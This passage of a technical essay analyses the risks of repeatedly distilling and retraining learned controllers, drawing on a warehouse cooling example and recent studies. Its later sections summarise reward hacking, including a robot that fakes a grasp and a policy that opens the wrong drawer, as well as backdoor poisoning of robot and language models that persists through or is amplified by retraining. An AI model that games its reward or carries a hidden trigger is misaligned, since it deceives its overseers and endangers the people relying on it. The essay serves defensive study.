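The deployed student determines which states and actions appear in the month's log. If it lets the air get warm, the log will contain many records of warm air. Engineers who start the next student from the deployed one's weights also pass on its behavior directly.

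Suppose the deployed policy opens the valve to 60% on the hottest afternoons. The next student is too small to reproduce the teacher's peaks and stops at 58%. The engineers discard the old logs and keep the next teacher close to the newly logged actions, so it also stops at 58%, and its student stops at 56%. After twelve rounds, the largest opening is 36%. Each student stayed within 2 percentage points of its teacher and of the version it replaced, so a gate that allowed a difference of 3 points would have accepted all twelve. If the engineers had kept the first month's log, later teachers could have learned that 60% worked better.

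Improvements can also carry over from one update to the next. A student that holds the temperature steady records many states that a less accurate one rarely reaches, and the next teacher can learn to save energy in those states.

### A teacher that changes between rounds

DAgger's guarantee assumes a fixed teacher. Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019), in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, extended this kind of analysis to a teacher that changes while the student learns. In round $i$, the student $\pi_i$ runs the system and the current teacher $\eta_i$ labels the states it reaches. The loss of any policy $\pi$ in that round is its average squared distance from a teacher $\eta$ in those states:

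$$l_i(\pi, \eta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_i}\left[\,\|\pi(s) - \eta(s)\|^2\right]$$

Regret is the students' total loss over $N$ rounds minus the total loss of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight. Balakrishna and colleagues measure both against the final teacher $\eta_N$, although the students learned from the labels of earlier teachers. They prove that

$$\text{Regret}(\eta_N) \le \text{Regret}(\eta_1, \dots, \eta_N) + 4\delta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_i}\left[\,\|\eta_N(s) - \eta_i(s)\|\right]$$

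The first term on the right is the ordinary regret, with each student scored against the teacher of its own round. The second is the extra regret from changes in the teacher, where $\delta$ is the largest possible distance between two actions. Replacing one teacher's label with another's changes a squared error by at most $2\delta$ times the distance between the labels. The proof applies this bound twice, once for the students and once for the best policy in hindsight, which gives the factor $4\delta$.

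The ordinary regret grows more slowly than $N$ for methods such as DAgger if the loss is strongly convex, as in the previous section. The analysis also assumes a bounded range of actions, a deterministic teacher, and a student whose actions change at a bounded rate as its parameters change. For the extra term to grow more slowly than $N$ too, the gap between the labels of $\eta_i$ and those of all later teachers must shrink to zero in every state as $i$ grows. The average regret per round then tends to zero. A stronger version of the theorem compares each student with the best policy for that student's own states, but it requires that small changes in the student's parameters have only a limited effect on its runs.

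Even if the teacher converges, the bound can be too loose to be useful for years. Suppose the warehouse's valve openings range from 0 to 1, so that $\delta = 1$, and the teacher in round $i$ is $20/i$ percentage points away from the final one. After 12 monthly rounds, the extra term averages about 0.20 per round, which, as a squared error, is equivalent to a gap of 45 percentage points. After 120 rounds, or ten years, the equivalent gap is still 19 points. A teacher that adapts to the seasons or to equipment wear may never converge.

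The theorem also does not protect against a teacher that settles on bad behaviour. Its loss measures the distance between actions and does not include energy use or temperature. If successive teachers converge on keeping the valve closed, a student that keeps it closed has zero loss while the food spoils. Balakrishna and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume the teacher earns more reward as it trains on the student's data, which is not true in the warehouse example above. The teacher may also stop changing because logs with little variation no longer contain evidence of anything better.

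Their experiments support the assumption on fairly simple tasks. The teacher was a planner that learned a model of the robot's motion from the student's runs and used it to search for good actions. After each run, the researchers retrained the student on the planner's labels with DAgger. On two simulated robot-arm tasks, the student closely matched the planner, which performed about as well as one that had collected its own data. On a da Vinci surgical robot, the student also tracked the planner when reaching for target positions and computed its actions about 20 times faster. The gap between them took longer to close with two arms than with one. This is rare evidence from a physical robot with a separate teacher and student that both keep changing, but the method has no gate.

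### How far the student lags behind

*Trust Region Policy Distillation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler formula for how copying errors accumulate, proved for language models with a fixed teacher. At each step, the method trains the student to match a mixture of probabilities, with a share $a$ from the teacher and $1-a$ from the student itself. Ordinary on-policy distillation can penalise a word without limit if the teacher would almost never choose it. With the mixture, the training signal for a single word cannot fall below $\ln(1-a)$, which is about −0.22 for $a = 0.2$.

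Let $d_k$ be the distance between student and teacher after $k$ steps, measured by adding up the absolute differences between their probabilities and averaging over prompts. It ranges from 0 to 2. A student that hit the mixture exactly would remove a share $a$ of the distance, but imperfect training adds an error of up to $e$:

$$d_{k+1} \le (1-a)\,d_k + e$$

This has the same form as the formula for deviations within a run, with $1-a$ in place of the plant's shrinkage factor. Applying it repeatedly gives

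$$d_k \le (1-a)^k d_0 + e\left[1 + (1-a) + \dots + (1-a)^{k-1}\right]$$

The first term approaches zero and the sum in brackets approaches $1/a$, so the upper bound on the distance approaches $e/a$. Each later step removes a fraction $a$ of an earlier error's remaining influence.

In the update loop, retraining also moves the teacher. The next step is a derivation made here and does not appear in Xie and colleagues' paper. Suppose the teacher moves by at most $m$ per round. The new student's distance from the new teacher cannot exceed its distance from the old teacher plus $m$, so

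$$d_{k+1} \le (1-a)\,d_k + e + m$$

and the distance settles at or below $(e+m)/a$. With $a = 0.2$, $e = 0.02$ and $m = 0.03$, the limit is 0.10 for a fixed teacher and 0.25 for a moving one. The table starts from a perfect copy.

| Round | Bound with a fixed teacher | Bound with a moving teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.122 |
| 6 | 0.074 | 0.184 |
| 12 | 0.093 | 0.233 |
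| Limit | 0.100 | 0.250 |

At a distance of 0.25, the two networks' probabilities for any given action differ by at most 12.5 percentage points on average. These figures apply just after the engineers retrain the teacher. If they measure the distance just after distillation instead, the limit is 0.22.

The choice of $a$ matters more when the teacher moves. Xie and colleagues note that a nearer target is easier to hit, so $e$ may shrink in proportion to $a$ and leave $e/a$ unchanged. But the teacher's movement does not depend on the student's step size. If $e$ is always a tenth of $a$, the moving-teacher limit is 0.70 at $a = 0.05$, 0.25 at $a = 0.2$ and 0.13 at $a = 1$. Small steps may make training more stable, but they leave the student copying an outdated teacher. A network small enough to train from scratch each round can aim directly at the newest teacher, which corresponds to $a = 1$.

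The formula guarantees that the student controller stays close to its current teacher only if the error $e$ stays bounded in every round and the distance covers the states the student will visit, not only those in the logs. Even then, the teacher itself can drift. If it moves by 0.03 in each of twelve rounds, it can end up 0.36 from where it began, and the student will have moved with it, whether or not the change is an improvement.

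### Gated Recursive Self-Improvement

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested what happens when a policy repeatedly learns from its own data in *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies*. They used a vision-language-action model (VLA) with 7 billion parameters on the Goal and Spatial groups of the LIBERO benchmark, each with ten simulated tasks. The same network acts and learns, so there is no separate teacher or distillation. After training on one human demonstration per task, the model succeeded in about 60% of runs.

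Each round has three blocks. In each block of the main experiment, the policy attempts each of 64 scenes eight times, and the simulator labels every attempt a success or failure. The policy then trains on the results with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that favours actions from attempts that did better than the average for their scene. A scene therefore provides no training signal if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail.

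At the end of the round, the new policy and its predecessor are tested on the same 200 newly drawn scenes. The gate accepts the new policy if its success rate is at least as high as its predecessor's. Final tests ran on the benchmark's 500 standard scenes and 1,000 new ones, none of which were used in training or selection.

The first comparison varied which policy produced the data over twelve rounds. In one version, the latest policy made the attempts. In the other, the frozen initial policy made all of them, while the learning policy kept changing. The table gives averages over three training runs, in percentage points.

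| Test | Change with data from the latest policy | Change with data from the frozen policy | Final difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, standard scenes | +0.93 | −5.80 | 7.84 (5.22 to 10.49) |
| Goal, new scenes | +3.54 | −3.76 | 7.30 (5.47 to 9.20) |
| Spatial, standard scenes | +0.40 | −7.93 | 8.67 (6.76 to 10.69) |
| Spatial, new scenes | +7.38 | −1.25 | 8.63 (7.17 to 10.10) |

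(The differences on standard scenes include extra test runs, so they do not exactly match the changes.)

Training on data from the latest policy gave better results than training on frozen data in every run and on every test. Much of the difference came from the policy trained on frozen data getting worse. On the standard scenes, the policy trained on its own latest attempts barely improved over twelve rounds. The advantage also took time to appear. In an earlier six-round test on Goal, it was 1.72 points (interval −0.28 to 3.68), below the 2-point threshold the researchers had set in advance.

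The version with frozen data declined despite having the same gate, probably because some harmful updates passed by chance. With 200 scenes, the measured difference between a new policy and its predecessor typically varied by about 3.4 points. If that variation follows a bell curve, the gate would accept a policy that is truly 2 points worse about 28% of the time, but one that is 10 points worse only about once in 600 attempts. Several 2-point losses can add up over repeated updates.

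The second comparison tested the gate over six rounds, using a deliberately poor training method in which the policy imitated its own successful attempts. One version rejected updates that failed the gate, and the other accepted every update.

| Test | Advantage of the gate, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, standard scenes | 13.60 | 10.53 to 16.76 |
| Goal, new scenes | 15.47 | 13.20 to 17.77 |
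| Spatial, standard scenes | 13.00 | 10.44 to 15.60 |
| Spatial, new scenes | 8.37 | 6.67 to 10.07 |

On the standard Spatial scenes, success fell from 59.33% to 45.53% without the gate and from 60.20% to 58.00% with it. Some additional runs without the gate collapsed. One on Goal fell to 5.5%, and one on Spatial to 1.2%, while the matching run with the gate kept 55.13%. The gate prevented most of the damage, but it could not improve the candidates that a poor training method produced. When a language model could change the training settings between rounds, success on new scenes rose by a further 4.33 points on Goal and 3.60 on Spatial. Those runs also trained two candidates per round instead of one, which may account for part of the gain.

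All these intervals describe uncertainty about the test scenes. They do not fully cover variation between training runs, and each comparison in the two tables used only three runs. The result is clearest for the gate, because the drops without it were large and occurred in every run.

In one run, a gate protected the policy while its training data deteriorated. Success during practice fell from 58% in round 6 to 32%, then 10%, and eventually 3%, while the accepted policy still scored 64.5% in validation. From round 8 onwards, the gate rejected all but one of the candidates. The researchers excluded these later rounds from a comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning, and disclosed that they decided to do so after seeing the results. Practice used randomly sampled actions, whereas validation used the policy's most likely actions, which may explain why only practice suffered. At the warehouse,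 engineers should monitor log quality and the number of rejected candidates as well as the deployed policy's performance.

### A setback in F4R

The gate in those experiments used an average over ten tasks, which can hide a drop in performance on one of them. F4R, the method Yu and colleagues used to rebuild a robot's failures in a simulator, had such a drop in a test of two update cycles on a real robot arm. F4R has one policy and no separate teacher.

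| Task | Start | After cycle 1 | After cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup on a coaster | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| Putting fruit in a basket | 65% | 100% | 95% |
| Average | 62.5% | 75% | 92.5% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that the first update exposed or introduced failures that the training scenes did not cover. If the cup task followed their usual protocol of 20 trials per task, the drop amounts to two runs and could be chance. In a separate test of three cycles, success at bowl stacking rose from 30% to 80%, then 90%, then 95%, while success at fruit picking rose from 40% to 100% and stayed there.

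A gate based on the average would have accepted the first update, while one that allowed no loss on any task would have rejected it and given up a gain of seven runs in 20 on the fruit task. RECAP had a similar setback after its first round of box assembly. A temporary loss may be acceptable in a laboratory, but the operators of a warehouse full of food would do better to keep the old policy in service and collect the candidate's failures in a simulator.

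### Model collapse and error avalanches

Researchers have studied repeated self-training more extensively in models that generate text or images. When a model trains repeatedly on its own output, its performance can degrade, which is called model collapse. Rare cases are especially easy to lose. Suppose each generation learns from 100 examples, and each example has a 1% chance of containing a certain case. The case then has a 37% chance of being missing from all 100. If it is missing, the next model never produces it, so later generations cannot learn it.

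In a related problem, called an error avalanche, wrong labels make the next model worse, and that model then produces more wrong labels. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) studied avalanches in small language models that learned arithmetic and mazes. Each model first trained on correct answers to easy problems. In each later round, it answered slightly harder problems and trained on its own answers.

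The outcome depended on how accurate those answers were. When the researchers wrote numbers with the last digit first, the model progressed from 16-digit to 100-digit addition without filtering. With numbers in the usual order, which is harder for these models, performance collapsed within ten rounds. The wrong answers were often too short, so the researchers discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the same batch. The model then progressed from 10-digit to 70-digit numbers with over 98% accuracy.

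For multiplication, five models were trained separately, and an answer was kept only if at least four agreed. This raised the accuracy of the training answers from 31% to 93.3% on five-digit by six-digit problems. Without filtering, accuracy on six-digit by six-digit problems was only 13.7% after seven rounds. Combining voting with the length filter made it nearly perfect.

The recurrence from *Trust Region Policy Distillation* can illustrate when an avalanche starts, if the training error grows with the student's distance from the teacher. This is again an extension made here. Replace $e$ with $e + c\,d_k$, where $c$ measures how strongly a poor student spoils the next round's data:

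$$d_{k+1} \le (1-a+c)\,d_k + e + m$$

With the earlier figures and $c = 0.1$, the limit doubles from 0.25 to 0.50. If $c$ is larger than $a$, the bound grows every round and no longer guarantees that the distance settles. A filter or gate can help by reducing $c$, even if it does not remove every error.

### Which remedies may work for controllers

Controllers have an advantage over models that learn from their own answers, because the plant determines the result of each action the student chooses. If a 50% valve opening fails to cool the air, the thermometer records the failure regardless of what the student or teacher predicted. Hot afternoons also recur regardless of the policy. However, an action that the policy stops taking may never appear in the logs again, as in the example of the shrinking valve opening.

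Keeping old data is therefore a plausible remedy for controllers, because it preserves examples of rare states and of actions the controller no longer takes. The robot experiments on forgetting showed that even a small store of old examples can preserve skills. But old data cannot correct errors in situations it does not cover. Lee and colleagues kept all the original correct answers in the training data, but self-training without filtering still collapsed on the harder tasks. Old logs can also give the teacher wrong information once the plant has changed.

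For controllers, outside verification can come from meters, thermometers and tests in a good simulator, which check the results of actions without relying on the critic that trained the teacher. Agreement between several separately trained teachers is weaker evidence, because teachers that learn from the same logs can share the same mistake, such as overrating an opening that is missing from those logs. Engineers could still use disagreement between teachers to find states where the student should not copy any of them.

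Verified data alone may not prevent a collapse in performance. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write programs, with an outside grader scoring every attempt. In one run, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps and fell almost to zero by step 200, although the set of problems stayed the same. Success rates also rose and then fell in shorter runs with several random seeds. Penalties for moving too far from earlier parameters did not prevent the decline.

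Saving and restoring earlier versions worked better in some of these experiments. Lin trained the model in chains of ten successive 20-step runs. When each run started from the best saved version and was shortened accordingly, the final success rate was 22.2%, compared with 11.8% without these measures. With GRPO, however, the same rule gave 17.0%, compared with 20.7% for GRPO alone, and one of its three chains collapsed in the last run. Each method was tested on only three to five chains.

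For the warehouse, these results favour testing several versions of the teacher during retraining instead of automatically distilling the last one. The engineers should also compare each candidate with both its immediate predecessor and a fixed early version. In the valve example, the difference from the predecessor is only 2 points every month, but the difference from the early version reaches 24 points by the end of the year.

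## Faults and tampering that pass from teacher to student

Comparing a candidate with its teacher or with earlier versions helps only if the teacher or one of those versions behaves well. A teacher can behave badly because its reward favours the wrong behaviour, because faulty sensors or labels have put errors into the logs, or because somebody has tampered with the data or the training software. Distillation can pass all of these faults to the student.

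### Why a perfect copy passes the test

Let $a^{\ast}$ be the right valve opening in some state, $a_\eta$ the teacher's choice and $a_\pi$ the student's. Then

$$|a_\pi - a^{\ast}| \ge |a_\eta - a^{\ast}| - |a_\pi - a_\eta|$$

A test of how closely the student matches the teacher measures only the gap between them, not the teacher's own error. If the teacher opens the valve 30 percentage points too little and the student is within 2 points of the teacher, the student is at least 28 points off. A stricter limit of 1 point raises that minimum to 29. A student that happened to avoid the fault would fail the test, while one that copied every flaw would score well. In a preliminary test by Jiang and colleagues, a robot copied a flaw in this way when it picked up its specialist's jitter.

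### Rewards that a policy can exploit

Suppose the warehouse's thermometer hangs beside the cooling coil. A teacher that earns reward for a low reading would learn to produce short bursts of cold water, which could chill the thermometer while the far shelves stay warm. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a similar case from 2017, in which people watched a simulated robot hand from one camera angle and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

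Measuring how often a robot completes its task sometimes exposes a faulty reward. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot never completed its task, although its predicted reward rose throughout training. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that this check would miss, because successes and errors rose together. The researchers trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images against an instruction. In simulation, the policy initially succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. When the reward was the simulator's own measure of task completion, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, which could be chance. Each figure combines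 five training runs.

The researchers then tested policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row.

| Policy | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The explanation lies in how Robometer scored the policy's early attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer runs 0.61 and all runs together only 0.32, because most failures achieved little. If training maximises reward with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the initial policy, the share of runs with outcome $c$ changes from $p_0(c)$ to

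$$p_{\text{new}}(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid c\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

where $r$ is the reward for a run. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. As a rough illustration, give every run the average score for its outcome and set $\beta = 0.5$. The formula then predicts 30% successes and 23% wrong drawers, close to the measured 27% and 25%.

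This suggests that, before training, engineers could run the initial policy, label the outcomes by hand, and see whether any kind of failure scores higher than the runs it could replace. This check correctly predicted the result in all nine of the project's studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. It took 120 to 512 labelled runs, compared with 5,040 runs in one round of training. But somebody must first think of the failure to look for. At the warehouse, engineers could compare the rewards in old logs with temperatures measured on the far shelves.

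### Faulty sensors and labels

A faulty sensor can mislead the teacher even if the reward formula is right. If the warehouse's only thermometer reads 1 degree low, the logs show well-cooled food, and the teacher learns to save energy by letting the air get 1 degree too warm. The deployed student reads the same thermometer, so the error doesn't appear in its logs either.

Scattered errors are a different problem, because a critic trained on many records can average out much of the random noise in rewards. Studies of corrupted logs often use such errors. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026), for example, compares learning methods after replacing 20% to 40% of the recorded actions with random ones. A method that does well on this test may still do badly when a thermometer reads low all month.

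The consistency of labelling errors also matters. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of language-model training, describes an automatic checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Training with this checker cut the model's true success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time.

A policy may learn to cause a sensor fault. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a simulated running robot whose motion sensor fails under hard impacts. The failure inflates the reward, so the policy can increase its reward by making the robot hit the ground harder. Engineers who treated this only as a hardware fault would overlook the policy's role in causing it.

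### Deliberate poisoning

Poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data or software. One aim is to plant a backdoor, so that the policy behaves normally until a certain object, pattern or reading triggers the behavior the attacker wants.

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, tested this with a tampered robot simulator. Policies trained in it learned to take a harmful action whenever a marker appeared. The poisoning rate was 1%, and the attacker could neither see nor change the rewards. The table gives averages over five training runs on standard simulated tasks, where a higher return is better.

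| Task | Harmful action when triggered | Return without trigger, poisoned | Return, clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |

The differences in return are about as large as the normal variation between runs, so an ordinary performance test would not reveal the tampering. The researchers demonstrated the effect on two physical robots but measured its reliability only in simulation. Retraining a teacher in a simulator avoids some weaknesses of the logs, but engineers then have to trust the simulator as well.

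Poisoned demonstrations can make a robot carry out an attacker's task instead of its own. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the demonstrations for four vision-language-action models. When the trigger was present, the simulated robots completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of runs on average. Without it, their success rate on normal tasks was only 3 to 4 percentage points below published results for clean models. But this attacker controlled the training process as well as the data. Two earlier methods succeeded in only about 8% to 18% of runs on average at the same poisoning rate, so the attack may be much harder for someone who can only add records to a log.

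Retraining on clean data doesn't reliably remove a planted behaviour. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) reports that retraining quickly overwrites some triggers in robot models, but that an attacker can design others to persist. In language models, retraining can make the behaviour more frequent. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) taught two models to send users' questions to an outside server. The models did this at most 0.2% of the time before reinforcement learning on clean data, and 40% to 98% of the time on the training questions afterwards. The server returned correct answers, so using it earned more reward. With a lower share of poisoned examples, the behaviour did not grow. Retraining could also amplify a planted action in a controller if that action raised its reward, for example by saving energy.

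### Which errors reach the student

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a known error in language-model teachers and measured how much of it passed to their students. The task was to score eight items and return them as a list. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on examples in which the list stopped after the seventh item with probability 0.2. The teachers then made this error in 19% to 22% of their answers, while the students initially made it in at most one of 808 answers.

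Each student was trained by on-policy distillation, once with forward KL and once with reverse KL. Both runs used the same starting model and prompts, and lasted 42 steps of 128 prompts. For comparison, students were also trained on the teacher's recorded answers. The last three columns show the rise in the student's error rate, in percentage points.

| Student | Teacher's error rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Recorded answers |
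|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 19.4% | 13.4 | under 0.05 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 21.8% | 19.6 | 0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 22.0% | 19.7 | under 0.05 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 22.0% | 16.4 | 0 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 22.0% | 14.8 | −0.1 | 22.6 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 20.8% | 23.4 | 0 | 20.0 |

Each combination of student and method had three to five training runs, so the two KL columns together cover 36 to 60 runs. Forward KL passed on more of the error than reverse KL in every matched pair of runs. The result was the same for a repeated item in the list and for two errors in database queries.

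The difference comes from the size of the updates. Let $q$ be the teacher's probability of making the error at a given point, $p$ the student's, and $\eta$ the learning rate. In a simplified model with two choices, the student's log-odds of making the error change at the rates

$$\text{forward: } 2\eta(q-p), \qquad \text{reverse: } 2\eta\,p(1-p)\left[\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

With $q = 0.2$ and $p = 0.0007$, these are about $0.4\eta$ and $0.008\eta$. Because of the factor $p$, a student trained with reverse KL is slow to learn anything it almost never does. When the researchers enlarged reverse KL's updates to match forward KL's at that one decision, the student picked up the error in every run with both student-teacher pairs they tried. The simple formula predicted the direction of the effect but not its speed.

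Both losses are smallest when the student matches the teacher, so reverse KL only delays the error. When Li and colleagues extended training to 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs made the error in 17% to 20% of answers, while the other five made it in at most one answer in 800. Students that already made the error in about 0.1% to 0.3% of answers learned it within 42 steps. If a warehouse student starts each month from the deployed student's weights, its training steps accumulate, so a fault that is absent after one round may appear after several.

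The same formula suggests that reverse KL would also delay improvements. If the deployed student almost never opens the valve to 90%, it would be slow to learn to do so from a better teacher. This is a prediction, because the study tested only errors. A student with a single output trained on squared error doesn't have this delay, because its updates grow with its distance from the teacher.

Tests that check only the student's most likely output can miss an error it learned from the teacher. The Qwen3 students' most likely answers stayed almost perfect even when their randomly sampled answers contained the error as often as the teacher's did. Engineers should therefore test a controller with sampled actions if it samples them in service.

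### Whether distillation removes hidden triggers

Unlike the planted list error, a hidden trigger has no visible effect on ordinary inputs. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model teachers that refused almost every request containing a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' recorded answers to ordinary prompts refused only 1.1% of triggered requests on average, hardly more than before training. Students trained to match the teachers' full probabilities on the same prompts refused 57.5% on average and up to 85.5%, although their training included no examples of the planted behaviour. These figures are for the trigger that transferred best, which consisted of common words. Matching full probabilities helps a student copy a teacher's skill, but it can also pass on a hidden fault.

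Image classifiers show a similar pattern. In *BackWeak* (2025), a student's response to the trigger rose from 18.5% to 99.5% as the weight on copying the teacher rather than learning from correct labels increased from 0.1 to 0.9.

*TMT* (2026) uses distillation to remove triggers from simulated robot policies. A frozen copy of the poisoned policy chooses an action from a view without the trigger, and the student learns to take the same action whether or not the trigger is added to that view. For three kinds of attack, task success with the trigger present rose from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5%, while success without it changed by at most 2.2 points. But engineers can use this method only if they can reproduce the trigger. None of these three studies tests ordinary distillation of a poisoned controller, so engineers should not rely on it to clean one.

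### Defences and their costs

A provenance record lists the machine, sensor and software version that produced each log entry, and anyone who has changed the entry since. Engineers can use it to remove suspect data and retrain, but keeping it requires storage, access controls and staff time. It can't show that a reading was true, because a thermometer can still be wrong when its readings are properly recorded. Simulators and pretrained models need similar records. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code engineers can inspect, though they note that inspection can miss tampering.

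Operators with many sites can limit each site's share of the training data. With 20 warehouses weighted equally, one compromised site supplies 5%, well above the 1% used in the poisoning experiments. Keeping each site to 1% would take at least 100 warehouses. A limit also discards data from unusual sites, which may be the only ones with records of rare conditions. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training methods with a lower bound on expected reward for a given amount of poisoning, but the bound is useful only if that amount is a realistic estimate.

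An independent thermometer on the far shelves, left out of the reward, would expose both the misplaced sensor and the one that reads low. It needs its own wiring and calibration, and staff have to investigate when the readings disagree. Extra sensors can also make backdoor triggers less reliable. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) finds that a fixed visual trigger works less well on a mobile robot that also uses sensors the attacker can't control. The paper also develops an attack that adapts to this, so extra sensors are only a partial defence.

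Another option is to train several teachers on separate data. *COPA* (2022) divides the recorded runs into parts that don't overlap, trains a policy on each part and combines the policies. Suppose nine teachers vote on the valve opening, and seven choose 60% while two choose 90%. An attacker who controls two parts of the data can change the vote to five against four at most, so the warehouse still uses 60%. An attacker who controls three parts can win. This method requires training nine teachers, each on only a ninth of the data, with few hot afternoons. The guarantee covers the vote but not a student that copies it imperfectly, and splitting the logs does not help if the readings in every part come from the same faulty thermometer.

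Engineers can also keep a protected set of old scenarios that nobody can use for training or change without approval. They run both the new teacher and the new student on these scenarios in a simulator and check temperatures and energy use directly, since a learned judge may miss the same faults as the reward model. This can reveal a fault that both networks share if the scenarios include the conditions that trigger it. If those conditions occur in one state in 1,000, a random set of 500 states has a 61% chance of missing them. The set also needs revising when the plant changes, and every revision gives someone a chance to tamper with it.

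## Limits on the gap between student and teacher

The simplest pre-deployment check compares the student's actions with the teacher's and rejects the student if they differ by more than a set tolerance. Engineers need to justify that tolerance and find a way to verify that the student stays within it in states they have not tested.

### A tolerance for the cooling valve

They can work backwards from the deviation the plant can bear. Suppose the warehouse's air must stay below 5.0 degrees, and that in simulation the teacher never lets it pass 4.8, even on the worst days. That leaves 0.2 degrees for copying errors. By the deviation formula, a student whose valve opening stays within $h$ of the teacher's ends up less than $bh/(1-r)$ from the temperature the teacher would have produced in the same weather. With the earlier values of $r = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$, the tolerance is

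$$h = \frac{0.2\,(1-r)}{b} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.5} = 0.04$$

or 4 percentage points.

The limit has to hold only in the states the student visits. If the student is within 0.2 degrees of the teacher's run and its action is within 4 points of the teacher's, then a minute later the deviation is at most $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.2$ degrees. The student therefore stays within that band, so the engineers only need to check the states inside it.

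The tolerance depends heavily on $r$. If deviations shrink by 2% a minute instead of 10%, it falls to 0.8 points. If they do not shrink at all, it is about 0.03 points for a one-day run.

### A planner designed to withstand copying errors

Model predictive control offers a version of this method with a proof. At each step, the controller uses a model of the plant to compare sequences of future actions and picks the one that best meets its objective while keeping the plant within its limits. It carries out only the first action, then plans again from the next measurement. Planning can be too slow for cheap hardware, so engineers train a network to copy the planner. The planner is the teacher, but it does not learn, so this work covers distillation and the gate but not retraining.

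Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, first design a planner that still works if each of its actions is wrong by up to a chosen amount $\eta$. To leave room for those errors, it plans with tighter limits than the real ones. For a state $k$ steps ahead, it shrinks the limits by the fraction

$$\epsilon_k = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,k}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}$$

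where $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\eta$, and $\rho$, a number below 1, describes how quickly the plant can recover from a deviation. This is the sum from the deviation formula with $\sqrt{\rho}$ in place of $r$.

Their example is a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, in which the action is the flow of coolant. They set $\eta$ to 0.0051, about 0.25% of the flow's range. The planner looks 180 steps ahead, and with the published values its limits are about 27% tighter by the end of the plan. On the same problem, an older planner design would have tolerated an error of at most $10^{-41}$, far too small for any network to reach in training.

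The researchers computed the planner's action in 1.6 million states and trained a network with about 100 hidden units to copy it. They then ran the network in simulation from 34,980 random starting states. Each run ended in a small region around the target, where a simple controller with its own proof can take over. A run passed only if the network stayed within $\eta$ of the planner at every step, and 99.87% of runs passed. They therefore conclude, with 99% confidence, that the network keeps the reactor stable and within its limits from at least 99% of such starting states. A run that failed the test did not necessarily break a limit, because the reactor may tolerate a larger error than the proof allows.

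The whole procedure took about 500 hours on one computer. The finished network needed 3 milliseconds per action, compared with 0.71 seconds for the planner.

### How many trials a sampled limit needs

The confidence figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If $n$ independent trials each pass or fail, the probability that the true failure rate exceeds the observed one by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this probability to $\delta$ gives

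$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of 0.01 and 99.9% confidence, $n = \ln(1000)/0.0002$, or about 34,500 trials. Hertneck and colleagues used the two-sided form, which also limits how far the true rate can lie below the estimate. It replaces $1/\delta$ with $2/\delta$, which would raise the requirement to about 38,000 trials.

Because the inequality holds for any failure rate, it requires more trials than necessary when failures are rare. If a student fails at a rate of 1% or more, the chance that it passes $n$ trials in a row is at most $0.99^n$. This drops below 0.001 at $n = 688$, so 688 trials without a failure show, with 99.9% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. A rule that allows one failure needs 920 trials, and the engineers must choose which rule to use before they start.

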